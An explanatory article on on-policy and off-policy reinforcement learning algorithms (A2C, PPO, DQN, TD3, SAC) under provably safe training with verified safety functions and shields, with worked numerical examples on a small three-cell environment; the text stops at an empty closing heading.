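# On-policy and off-policy reinforcement learning in provably safe training

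## Reinforcement learning with a hard safety guarantee

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot, a vehicle or a game-playing program learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Provably safe reinforcement learning adds a verified check between the agent and its environment, so that no unsafe action takes effect even while the agent is still learning. An on-policy algorithm learns only from data its current decision rule has just produced, while an off-policy algorithm can also learn from stored data produced by other decision rules. Both kinds can run under the same check, which provides the safety guarantee. The choice of algorithm affects how well the agent learns under that check.

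### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition: a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution of starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ so distant rewards count for less. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

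Most algorithms estimate how good a situation is before they change the policy. The value function V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that first takes action a and follows the policy from then on. The Bellman equation links the two, because the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

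Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)], where V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions.

The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

In one example, an agent stands on a narrow shelf of three cells. In each cell it can go left, stay or go right. A wall blocks the way left from the first cell, and going right from the third sends the agent over a ledge and ends the episode. Every step that ends in the third cell earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. An episode lasts at most two steps, and γ is 0.9. Early in training, the policy is still the same in every cell, going left with probability 0.2, staying with 0.3 and going right with 0.5.

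In the third cell with one step to go, only staying earns a reward, so V = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. With two steps to go, an agent in the second cell that goes right earns 1 and lands in the third cell, where the policy is worth 0.3, so Q = 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.27. If it stays, it earns nothing on that step and has a 0.5 chance of going right for a reward of 1 on the last step, so Q = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If it goes left, it earns nothing on either step, so Q = 0. The average of these three values, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, is V = 0.77.

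| | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second cell, two steps to go: Q | 0 | 0.45 | 1.27 |
| Second cell, two steps to go: advantage | −0.77 | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| Third cell, one step to go: Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third cell, one step to go: advantage | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

An algorithm that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely will learn to go right from the second cell and to stay in the third. But under this reward, going left from the third cell, which is harmless, has exactly the same advantage as going over the ledge.

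### Why learning by trial and error does harm

The agent starts without these numbers and estimates them from transitions it has experienced. It therefore has to try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, which is called exploration. An untrained network has no information that distinguishes the third cell from the second. Going right is a good choice in one and disastrous in the other, and an agent without prior knowledge learns this by falling.

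An agent's mistakes during exploration do no harm in a simulator. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product and may, while exploring, damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei observed that developers trained most agents in simulation, but expected more training to move to the real world because some things, such as human behaviour, are hard to simulate.

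Agents can also keep causing harm after they stop exploring. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) trained five common algorithms on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. The versions without a safety check still violated the safety limits after their performance had levelled off.

### Three degrees of safety

"Safe reinforcement learning" covers methods whose safety guarantees differ widely in strength. Krasowski and colleagues sort them into three groups: soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees.

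Soft constraints put safety into the objective, most simply by subtracting a penalty from the reward when something goes wrong. A penalty of 10 for falling would lower the value of going right in the third cell far below that of going left, but the agent still has to fall, perhaps many times, before its estimates reflect the penalty. Designers can also overlook a case when they write the reward, and even with a correct reward, a trained policy can fail in states unlike those in its training.

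A more careful version keeps reward and safety apart. In a constrained Markov decision process each step also incurs a cost, and the agent maximises its expected return subject to a limit d on its expected total cost. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, looks at each update for the best policy among those that lie close to the current one and whose estimated cost stays within d. The estimate is good only near the current policy, so the new policy can overshoot the limit, by at most

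√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest average divergence that the update allows between the old and the new policy, and ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute size. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ε comes to about 1,400. This is a worst case, and in simulated locomotion CPO did enforce its limits. Still, a bound as loose as that cannot rule out a collision, and the authors themselves claim only "near-constraint satisfaction".

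PPO-Lagrangian builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that keeps each change of the policy small. It subtracts the cost, times a multiplier λ, from what the agent maximises. λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls again afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation. Because λ lags behind the agent's behaviour, it can rise too slowly to keep the policy within the limit, and both λ and the policy can then oscillate. Later variants damp the oscillation with extra control terms.

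A multiplier that adjusted faster would not solve the deeper problem that the limit applies to an average. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that violations can be frequent even when the expected cost meets its threshold, because the threshold does not constrain the tail of the distribution. Suppose the limit is 25, a setting that *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) cites from the benchmark suite Safety Gymnasium. A policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred, and none in the rest, averages 10 and so meets the limit. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) notes that a limit on cumulative cost can also permit a brief local violation within a single trajectory, which for a quadrotor among obstacles may be a crash.

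Setting the limit to zero closes this gap in theory, since costs are never negative and an average of zero therefore rules out any violation. Wagner and colleagues argue that existing methods handle a zero limit badly in practice. Lagrangian methods end up either unsafe or too cautious to finish the task, and CPO uses its updates to reduce cost and earns little reward. Wagner and colleagues report better results with their own algorithm, but it also has to incur costs to learn what is costly, and they assume that training takes place in simulation or another setting where damage is contained. Soft constraints have the advantage of needing no model of the environment, which makes them a reasonable choice where a violation is only a nuisance.

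One way to guarantee a limit on the probability of harm is a shield, a safety mechanism between agent and environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a probabilistic shield that accepts an action if the agent could still keep its probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps at or below a threshold. In the article's example, a delivery drone flies in gusty wind, h is 20, and the threshold is 0, 3 or 5 per cent. The drones that were allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than the drone allowed none, which took a long detour around a building.

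The shield applies its threshold to each step separately, however, so an agent can keep taking individually acceptable risks until the risk over the whole episode exceeds what the designer intended. Other methods have guarantees that depend on a learned component. For example, *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) bounds the expected cost during training, but the bound depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future cost. These intermediate methods are most useful where nobody can firmly bound the errors of sensors and models.

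"Provably safe" here refers only to methods that give hard guarantees, which exclude all safety violations, both in training and in use. This definition, from Krasowski and colleagues, leaves out methods that train a policy freely and verify it at the end. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends keeping the safety check in place even when training in a simulator, to reduce the gap between simulation and the real system.

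### The safety function

The check is a function φ(s, a) that returns 1 if it has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. A state is safe if the system meets every safety specification in it. The function accepts an action only if every state the action could lead to is safe and has at least one action that φ accepts. The second condition is needed because a violation can be unavoidable even from a safe state. For example, a car one metre from a wall at full speed has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The accepted actions in state s form its provably safe action set, Aφ(s), and the state is provably safe if this set contains at least one action.

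The function may reject a safe action, because verification uses conservative approximations, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

In the third cell of the shelf, φ rejects only going right, so the provably safe action set there is {left, stay}. In the second cell, it accepts all three actions. Now suppose the third cell is icy, so the agent slides over the ledge whatever it does there. Standing in the third cell still violates nothing, but φ can no longer accept any action there, so it must reject going right in the second cell.

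Krasowski and colleagues prove that a system which starts in a provably safe state can stay safe until the end of the episode. The proof is an induction over time steps:

1. The starting state is provably safe by assumption, so it is safe and has at least one accepted action.
2. Suppose the state at step t is provably safe, and let the system execute any action from its provably safe action set. By the definition of φ, every state that can follow is safe and has an accepted action of its own. Whatever happens, the state at step t + 1 is again provably safe.
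3. The argument repeats until the episode ends. The final state only has to be safe, since no action follows it.

The second step of the proof works for any accepted action, however the agent chose it and even if its network has learned nothing yet, so the proof holds for every learning algorithm. The safety mechanism only has to ensure that the executed action is an accepted one. It can replace an unsafe action, move it to the nearest safe one, or offer the agent only safe actions.

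The proof depends on several assumptions about the world. The model inside φ must be conformant, which means that it covers everything the real system might do that matters for safety. It can be much simpler than the real dynamics, as long as it never underestimates the uncertainty. Disturbances such as wind or friction must have known bounds, because no plan can guarantee safety against a gust of unlimited strength. The system must also observe its own state to within known noise bounds, so in a self-driving car someone has to verify the perception software too. If the camera mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the car may hit the pedestrian even though the shield keeps the agent out of the model's collision state. In traffic or around people, engineers often also settle for a weaker specification, which does not count a collision as a violation if another party made it unavoidable.

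A safety function that rejects too many actions can prevent an agent from doing its task. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that stays safe by standing at the side of the road forever.

### How engineers compute the check

The definition of φ refers to itself because an action is acceptable only if acceptable actions follow. Several methods from verification and control theory resolve this self-reference, each suited to different systems.

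Model checking works on a finite model. The algorithm marks all unsafe states, then marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked one, and repeats until nothing changes. The unmarked states are provably safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a demonstration in which a drone delivers packages while a second drone, modelled as an adversary, tries to ram it. The shielded agent never collided in training and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. The largest models in this line of work have billions of states, and realistic ones may need more.

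Reachability analysis handles continuous states. It computes a set that encloses every state the system could reach under an action and all permitted disturbances, and tests whether that set stays within the safe region. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variant works with regions of almost any shape, but becomes infeasible above about four state dimensions. Set-based variants scale much better but restrict the shapes that regions can take.

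A control barrier function assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A safety check then limits how fast an action may decrease this number, and allows no decrease at the edge. The check takes little computation for many systems, but finding a suitable function is hard, particularly when obstacles move.

A check based on predictive control accepts an action if it can find a sequence of further actions that avoids all unsafe states and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. If it can't find a new sequence, the system continues with the previous one.

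Theorem proving derives safety from logical formulas about the system's physics. It yields one monitor that checks actions and another that checks whether the observed motion still fits the model. The guarantee holds if the model is correct. In a later version of the method, it holds if at least one of several candidate models is correct.

All of these methods become harder to use as the number of state variables grows. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the safe region from a learned backup policy that steers the system back to a certified set. It handles robotic tasks with up to 10 state dimensions, where earlier provably safe methods struggle or become impractical. Its check also does not restrict the learning algorithm.

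## How on-policy and off-policy algorithms learn

Every standard reinforcement learning algorithm follows the same basic loop, which Levine and colleagues describe. A behaviour policy chooses actions in the environment, and each step produces a transition, which consists of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The algorithm then uses transitions to update the policy. Most on-policy algorithms do this by estimating how the expected return changes with the policy, which requires data from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms estimate the values of actions, which they can also learn from data produced by other policies.

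### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for all the weights of the policy network. The expected return J(θ) is an average over trajectories, where a trajectory τ is a complete sequence of states and actions:

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) · R(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the current policy, and R(τ) is its return. To raise J, the algorithm needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises J fastest. The return of a given trajectory does not depend on θ, so only p(τ) changes with the weights. The identity ∇p = p · ∇log p turns the sum into an average that an agent can estimate by sampling:

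∇J = Σ p(τ) · ∇log p(τ) · R(τ) = E[∇log p(τ) · R(τ)]

The probability p(τ) is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the gradient removes every term that does not contain θ. Only the policy's terms remain:

∇J = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · R(τ)]

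The environment's probabilities have dropped out, so the algorithm can follow this gradient without a model of the environment.

This estimate is noisy, and there are two standard ways to reduce the noise. An action cannot influence rewards that came before it, so each term needs only the return from step t onwards. The algorithm can also subtract a baseline that depends on the state but not on the action. Action probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π over the policy's actions is zero, and the baseline does not change the average gradient. With V(s) as the baseline, the last factor becomes an estimate of the advantage, written Â:

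∇J ≈ E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Â(sₜ, aₜ)]

Strictly, a factor γᵗ belongs in front of each term, but implementations commonly leave it out.

The E in these formulas averages over trajectories of the current policy, because p(τ) in the original sum was the current policy's probability. Data from another policy gives a different average, which can make the update wrong even if every advantage is exactly right. For example, in the second cell of the shelf, suppose the network holds one preference number per action and converts these into probabilities with softmax. The correct gradient for each preference is then the action's probability times its advantage. Now suppose the data comes from a different policy that goes left with probability 0.8 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.1.

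| | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the current policy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Advantage | −0.77 | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| Average update from the current policy's data | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Average update from the other policy's data | −0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Staying is worse than the policy's average choice, so the policy's preference for staying should fall. With the other policy's data, it rises instead, because the agent goes left in most of those samples, and every sample that makes going left less likely makes the other two actions, including staying, more likely.

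### Collecting, updating and discarding

The basic on-policy algorithm in Levine and colleagues' tutorial repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. For each step of each trajectory, add up the discounted rewards from that step onwards.
3. Fit a baseline to these returns and subtract it from them, which gives the advantage estimates.
4. Average ∇log π · Â over the recorded steps and move the weights a little in that direction.
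5. Discard the data and return to step 1.

Step 4 changes the policy, so the average over the old trajectories no longer equals the gradient of the current policy. The algorithm therefore discards them.

An advantage estimate from complete returns, as in steps 2 and 3, depends heavily on chance. Suppose the agent goes right from the second cell of the shelf and then happens to stay in the third, earning 1 each time. Its return is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and subtracting V = 0.77 gives an estimate of 1.13, although the true advantage of going right is 0.50. The excess comes from the lucky second action. An algorithm that also learns a value function can replace everything after the first reward with the discounted value of the next state. Its estimate is then 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.77 = 0.50, which is correct only because the example uses exact values. Early in training, the learned values are poor guesses,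 and their errors affect the estimate.

Generalised advantage estimation mixes the two approaches. It computes the one-step error δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) at every step and sums the errors, multiplying the error k steps ahead by (γλ)ᵏ. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step estimate of 0.50, and setting it to 1 gives the full-return estimate of 1.13. A common setting of 0.95 gives 1.10 in this example, so the estimate still relies mostly on real rewards.

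### Importance weights

Instead of discarding data from an earlier behaviour policy b, the algorithm can multiply each sample by the importance weight π(a|s) / b(a|s), where π is the current policy. This raises the influence of actions that π takes more often than b did. In the shelf example, the weights are 0.25 for going left, 3 for staying and 5 for going right, and they restore the correct average update. The method only works if b has some chance of taking every action that π might take.

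The correction becomes unreliable over many steps. Whether an agent reaches a given state depends on all its earlier actions, so the weight of a whole trajectory is the product of its per-step ratios. Over 50 steps, a constant ratio of 1.1 gives a weight of about 117, while a constant ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.005. A few trajectories then dominate the average. The average remains correct in principle, but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. For instance, if each ratio is either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the weight of a 50-step trajectory has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 70,000.

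One remedy is to cap the weights, which limits the variance but introduces some bias. The ACER algorithm combines a replay buffer with importance weights capped in this way, according to a 2018 survey also called *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The on-policy algorithms TRPO and PPO keep the ratios near 1 by keeping the policy close to the one that collected the data.

### A2C, TRPO and PPO

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is close to the basic loop. It trains two networks, a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) used to estimate advantages. A2C is based on A3C, which Mnih, Badia and colleagues introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A3C trains several agents in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Successive transitions from a single agent are similar, which makes training unstable. Parallel agents are usually in different situations,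 so their combined data is more varied. In A3C, each agent updates the shared network whenever it is ready. A2C instead collects data from all copies, typically five steps from each, then makes a single update and discards the data.

A2C has no protection against updates that are too large. Unlike in supervised learning, a bad update in reinforcement learning also affects the next batch of data, because the damaged policy collects it. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis on training environments, describes how this can lead A2C into poor behaviour that reinforces itself.

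Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the size of each update. In their derivation, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, started from a surrogate L, which estimates the new policy's return from the old policy's data. L accounts for the new policy's different actions but assumes that it visits the same states as the old one. This assumption causes little error if the policies are similar, and the authors proved a bound on the error:

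J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · D, with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here D is the largest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update never makes the policy worse, provided its advantages are exact. But with γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε, so large that it would permit only tiny steps. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and maximises L under a fixed limit on the average KL divergence. This lets the policy change at a useful speed, but the proof that it never gets worse no longer applies.

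PPO achieves a similar effect with a simpler calculation. It uses the ratio between the new and the old probability of the recorded action, ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s), which is a one-step importance weight. For each sample it maximises

min(ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · Â)

where clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) means ρ itself inside the range and the nearer end of the range otherwise. The clip range c is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.3. The ratio is 1.5, and clipping reduces it to 1.2.

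| Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No further increase |
| −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Full pressure to decrease |

With the positive advantage, the action's probability should increase and already has. The minimum is the clipped term, which stays at 2.4 even if the probability grows further, so this sample contributes no gradient. With the negative advantage, the probability should have decreased but has increased, perhaps because of updates for other samples. The minimum is the unclipped term, whose gradient pushes the probability back down.

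The clip allows PPO to use each batch more than once. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots by collecting 2,048 steps at a time and passing over them ten times in minibatches of 64, making 320 updates before collecting new data. Strictly speaking, only the first of these updates is on-policy, since the policy has changed by the second. Researchers still class PPO as on-policy because the data never comes from a policy more than one round old and the clip discourages large changes within the round. Schulman and colleagues also tested the same procedure without the clip. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 over seven tasks with a clip range of 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping.

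However, the clip only removes the incentive to move a sample's ratio further. All samples share the same network, so an update for one can still push another's ratio far outside the range. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that the clip is neither a hard trust region nor a safety guarantee.

A2C is PPO with particular settings. If PPO makes one pass over an undivided batch, the ratio is 1, the clip has no effect, and the gradient equals A2C's. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022), in *A2C is a special case of PPO*, matched the remaining settings, such as the optimiser and the five-step batches, and trained both on a pole-balancing task. After 3,000 steps the two models were identical. A study that finds PPO better than A2C has therefore compared two configurations of one algorithm, and other settings of PPO might give a different result.

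### Q-learning and SARSA

Q-learning does not need a policy gradient. It learns the action values of the best possible policy directly, and the agent then acts well by choosing the action with the highest value. After each transition, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′.

This target is equally valid whether the action came from the current policy, an old policy, a human driver or a random number generator. Once the agent has taken action a in state s, the reward and the next state s′ depend only on the environment. The rest of the target comes from the algorithm's own estimates for s′, whatever the agent did there. The behaviour policy still matters because the algorithm cannot learn the value of actions that nobody has tried.

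SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, uses the target r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually took next. Its name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, which are the data used in each update. Suppose the agent on the shelf has just gone right from the second cell to the third, for a reward of 1, and has one step left. Staying in the third cell is worth 1, and the other two actions are worth 0. The Q-learning target is always 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The SARSA target is 1.9 if the agent then stays and 1 if it does anything else. Under the current policy, which stays with probability 0.3, the SARSA target averages 1.27.

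Q-learning thus values going right as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. SARSA accounts for the fact that this agent usually fails to stay and often goes over the ledge. If SARSA learned from an older policy's data, it would learn that policy's values.

### Deep Q-networks

Q-learning originally stored a separate value for every pair of state and action, which is impossible if the states are camera images. The deep Q-network (DQN) replaces this table with a neural network that takes in a state and outputs one value per action. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained it to play seven Atari games from raw pixels (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

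DQN collects its data with an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. In the Atari experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. The algorithm stores every transition in a replay buffer, which held the last million frames in these experiments, and trains on random batches of 32 transitions from it.

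Replay lets each transition contribute to many updates, which matters most for rare events. Random sampling also breaks up runs of similar transitions. Finally, replay dampens a feedback loop in which the policy determines its own training data. If the best-looking action is to move left, an agent that trains only on fresh data sees mostly the left-hand side of the game, and when its preference switches, its data switches too. A replay buffer mixes data from many earlier policies, which smooths out these swings. However, the algorithm must be able to learn off-policy, since the buffer holds mostly old data.

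An agent can learn more from some stored transitions than from others. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes a method that replays important transitions more often. DQN with this method outperformed DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

Later versions of DQN add a target network, a copy of the value network that the algorithm uses only to calculate targets. Without it, every update to the value network would also change the targets for the next update. The algorithm keeps the copy fixed for perhaps 1,000 iterations, then replaces it with a copy of the current network.

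DQN can only handle a limited number of actions, because computing its target requires finding the highest value among them. This is easy with three actions, but a quadrotor's rotor speeds can take infinitely many values, and it is impossible to check them all at every update.

### Off-policy actor-critic algorithms

For continuous actions, an off-policy algorithm can train a second network to find good actions. The general procedure in Levine and colleagues' tutorial has these steps:

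1. Act with the current policy for some steps and add the transitions to the replay buffer.
2. To train the critic, draw transitions from the buffer. For each one, draw a new action a′ from the current policy in state s′, and move Q(s, a) towards r + γ · Q(s′, a′).
3. To train the actor, draw states from the buffer. In each state, draw a new action from the current policy, and make it more likely if the critic rates it above the policy's average.
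4. Keep the data and return to step 1.

In step 2, the critic must use the stored action because r and s′ resulted from it. (A safety function that alters actions complicates this, because the executed action can then differ from the policy's.) The next action a′ comes from the current policy, so the critic learns the current policy's values even though older policies collected the data. Step 3 ignores the stored actions, and the tutorial's pseudocode includes the comment "do not use actions in the buffer!" there. It uses new actions from the current policy instead, so the old ones need no importance weights. The states still come from older policies, so the actor may be trained on situations that it no longer meets, and the algorithm does not correct for this mismatch.

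Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) was the first widely used algorithm of this type. Its actor outputs a single action for each state instead of a probability distribution. The critic's output is a smooth function of the action, so the algorithm can calculate which small change to the action would raise that output and adjust the actor in that direction. A deterministic actor would never explore, so DDPG adds random noise to its actions during training.

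DDPG makes good use of its data but is hard to tune, partly because it overestimates values. An algorithm that always picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose three actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The highest estimate is then +1 in seven cases out of eight, and averages 0.75. An actor trained to choose actions the critic rates highly has the same bias. The inflated values are then used in the targets for earlier states, which spreads the error. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) compared DDPG's value estimates with the returns it achieved on two simulated walking tasks and found clear overestimation on both.

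Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) makes three changes to DDPG. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. This can make the estimates too low, but underestimation does less harm than overestimation because the actor avoids underestimated actions. TD3 also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, so the critics have time to correct their errors before the actor follows them. Finally, it adds a little noise to the next action in the target. This prevents the actor from exploiting a narrow, spurious peak in the critics' estimates, and it gives higher values to actions that still work when slightly disturbed.

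The effect of each change depends on the task. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, removing the second critic lowered the average return from 4,185 to 850. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it raised the return slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793. Tuning can matter as much as the algorithm. On HalfCheetah, a standard implementation of DDPG reached 3,306, and a re-tuned version reached 8,577.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) returns to a policy with probabilities. It maximises the reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are:

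J = E[Σₜ (rₜ + α · H(π(·|sₜ)))]

The entropy H is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action and highest for one that chooses evenly among all actions. The temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. The entropy bonus keeps the agent exploring, and if two actions look equally good, the policy keeps using both. SAC calculates the next state's value in its targets as the average of Q(s′, a′) − α · log π(a′|s′) over new actions from the current policy, so it fits the general procedure above.

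Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, wanted to combine the data efficiency of off-policy learning with the stability that DDPG lacked, and reported very similar results across random seeds. The comparison between TD3 and SAC is less clear. Each paper reported that its algorithm beat the earlier ones, but Fujimoto and colleagues obtained much weaker results for SAC than Haarnoja and colleagues had published, and they discuss the discrepancy in their supplement. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes DDPG and TD3 as sensitive to exploration noise, errors in the critic and the choice of settings.

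### Why off-policy learning can diverge

The value estimates of an off-policy algorithm can grow without limit when it combines off-policy data with bootstrapping and function approximation. Bootstrapping means that the algorithm's targets contain its own estimates. With function approximation, one set of weights determines the values of many states, as in any neural network.

A standard example has two states and one weight, w. The estimated value of the first state is w, and that of the second is 2w. The first state always leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and every reward is 0, so the correct value of w is 0. Suppose w starts at 1 and γ is 0.9. An update on the first transition compares the estimate of 1 with a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it raises w. This raises the target by more than the estimate, which widens the gap between them. With a step size of 0.1, w grows by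 8 per cent at each update and reaches about 2,200 after 100 such updates.

An agent that learns from its own fresh data avoids this because it visits the second state as often as the first. The target at the second state is 0, and each update there lowers w by five times as much as an update on the first transition raises it. Divergence therefore requires data in which the first transition is more than five times as common as the second, which only another source could provide. The other two conditions are also necessary. If the algorithm used complete returns instead of its own estimates, every target would be 0. If each state had its own number, raising the first state's number would not raise the second's.

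Real replay buffers are rarely so lopsided, but they contain few examples of actions that the policy has only recently started to prefer. If the critic overestimates such an action, the buffer has little data to correct the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues observed this problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates converged whether or not the target network changed slowly. When the policy was also learning from the critic, a fast-changing target network made the estimates diverge wildly.

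Replay, slow target networks and twin critics reduce the risk of divergence but don't remove it. Levine and colleagues note that these algorithms violate the assumptions of the convergence proofs for Q-learning, yet generally converge in practice when the networks are large. With a safety function in place, a diverging critic worsens performance but does not make the agent unsafe.

### How the trade-off stands in 2026

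In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues summarised the usual view that on-policy training tends to be more stable but needs far more data. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still describes off-policy methods as more sample-efficient, meaning that they need less interaction to reach a given performance, and on-policy methods as more stable and simpler to implement. It adds that on-policy methods can train in less wall-clock time when data is easy to collect.

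The difference in sample efficiency still holds when an agent has only one environment to learn in. *FlashSAC* (2026), which presents a faster variant of SAC, reports that PPO did particularly poorly in such a test because it could not reuse its experience.

A single graphics processor can now run thousands of copies of a simulated environment at once, so an algorithm that needs more data can still train in less time. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares algorithms by elapsed time. PPO with 2,048 parallel environments often performed well sooner than SAC, although it used more data. The comparison somewhat favours PPO, because SAC ran with its default configuration rather than one designed for mass simulation.

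*Bridging the Gap* (2026) adapts SAC to massively parallel training of legged robots. The adapted version earns as much reward as PPO but takes longer to train. SAC needs larger networks, more updates per step of data and a learning rate about ten times smaller. The authors expect the gap to be hard to close. The *FlashSAC* results are more encouraging for off-policy learning because the algorithm, though designed for parallel simulation, also worked well with a single environment.

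The claim that on-policy algorithms are more stable has become weaker, at least for well-tuned versions of SAC. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with soft constraints, compares PPO and SAC on four tasks, with and without a Lagrangian penalty for costs. It controls how often SAC reuses each transition to keep the comparison fair. The two families reached similar rewards and costs, and neither was consistently better. Four tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the results do not support a general preference for either family.

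*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* therefore recommends choosing an algorithm according to whether fresh interaction or computing time is scarcer. An off-policy algorithm usually suits a physical robot, and PPO usually suits a fast simulator. Provably safe training can change this choice, because a safety function that takes long to compute makes each step slow even in a simulator, which makes reusing data more attractive.

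| Algorithm | Kind | Action space | Data kept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | On-policy | Discrete or continuous | Current batch, for one update | Needs much data; sensitive to step size |
| TRPO | On-policy | Discrete or continuous | Current batch, for one constrained update | Needs much data; complicated to implement |
| PPO | On-policy, nearly | Discrete or continuous | Current batch, for several passes | Needs much data; clip does not strictly limit the change |
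| SARSA | On-policy | Discrete | Latest transition and next action | Cannot learn current values from old data |
| Q-learning | Off-policy | Discrete | Latest transition, or a buffer | Overestimates values; can diverge with function approximation |
| DQN | Off-policy | Discrete | Replay buffer | Overestimates values; cannot handle continuous actions |
| DDPG | Off-policy | Continuous | Replay buffer | Overestimates values; very sensitive to settings |
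| TD3 | Off-policy | Continuous | Replay buffer | Sensitive to exploration noise; may underestimate values |
| SAC | Off-policy | Continuous in its original form | Replay buffer | More computation per step of data; slower than PPO in mass simulation |

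## What the source of training data means for safety

An agent can only do harm when it acts, so the way an algorithm gets its data determines when harm is possible and under which policy. Levine and colleagues contrast three arrangements in a diagram in their tutorial. The first two are the loops from the previous section, on-policy learning from fresh batches and off-policy learning from a growing replay buffer. In the third, the algorithm trains on a fixed dataset collected beforehand by another, possibly unknown, policy. The algorithm has no contact with the environment during training, so the trained policy first acts when it is deployed.

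### Online, off-policy and offline

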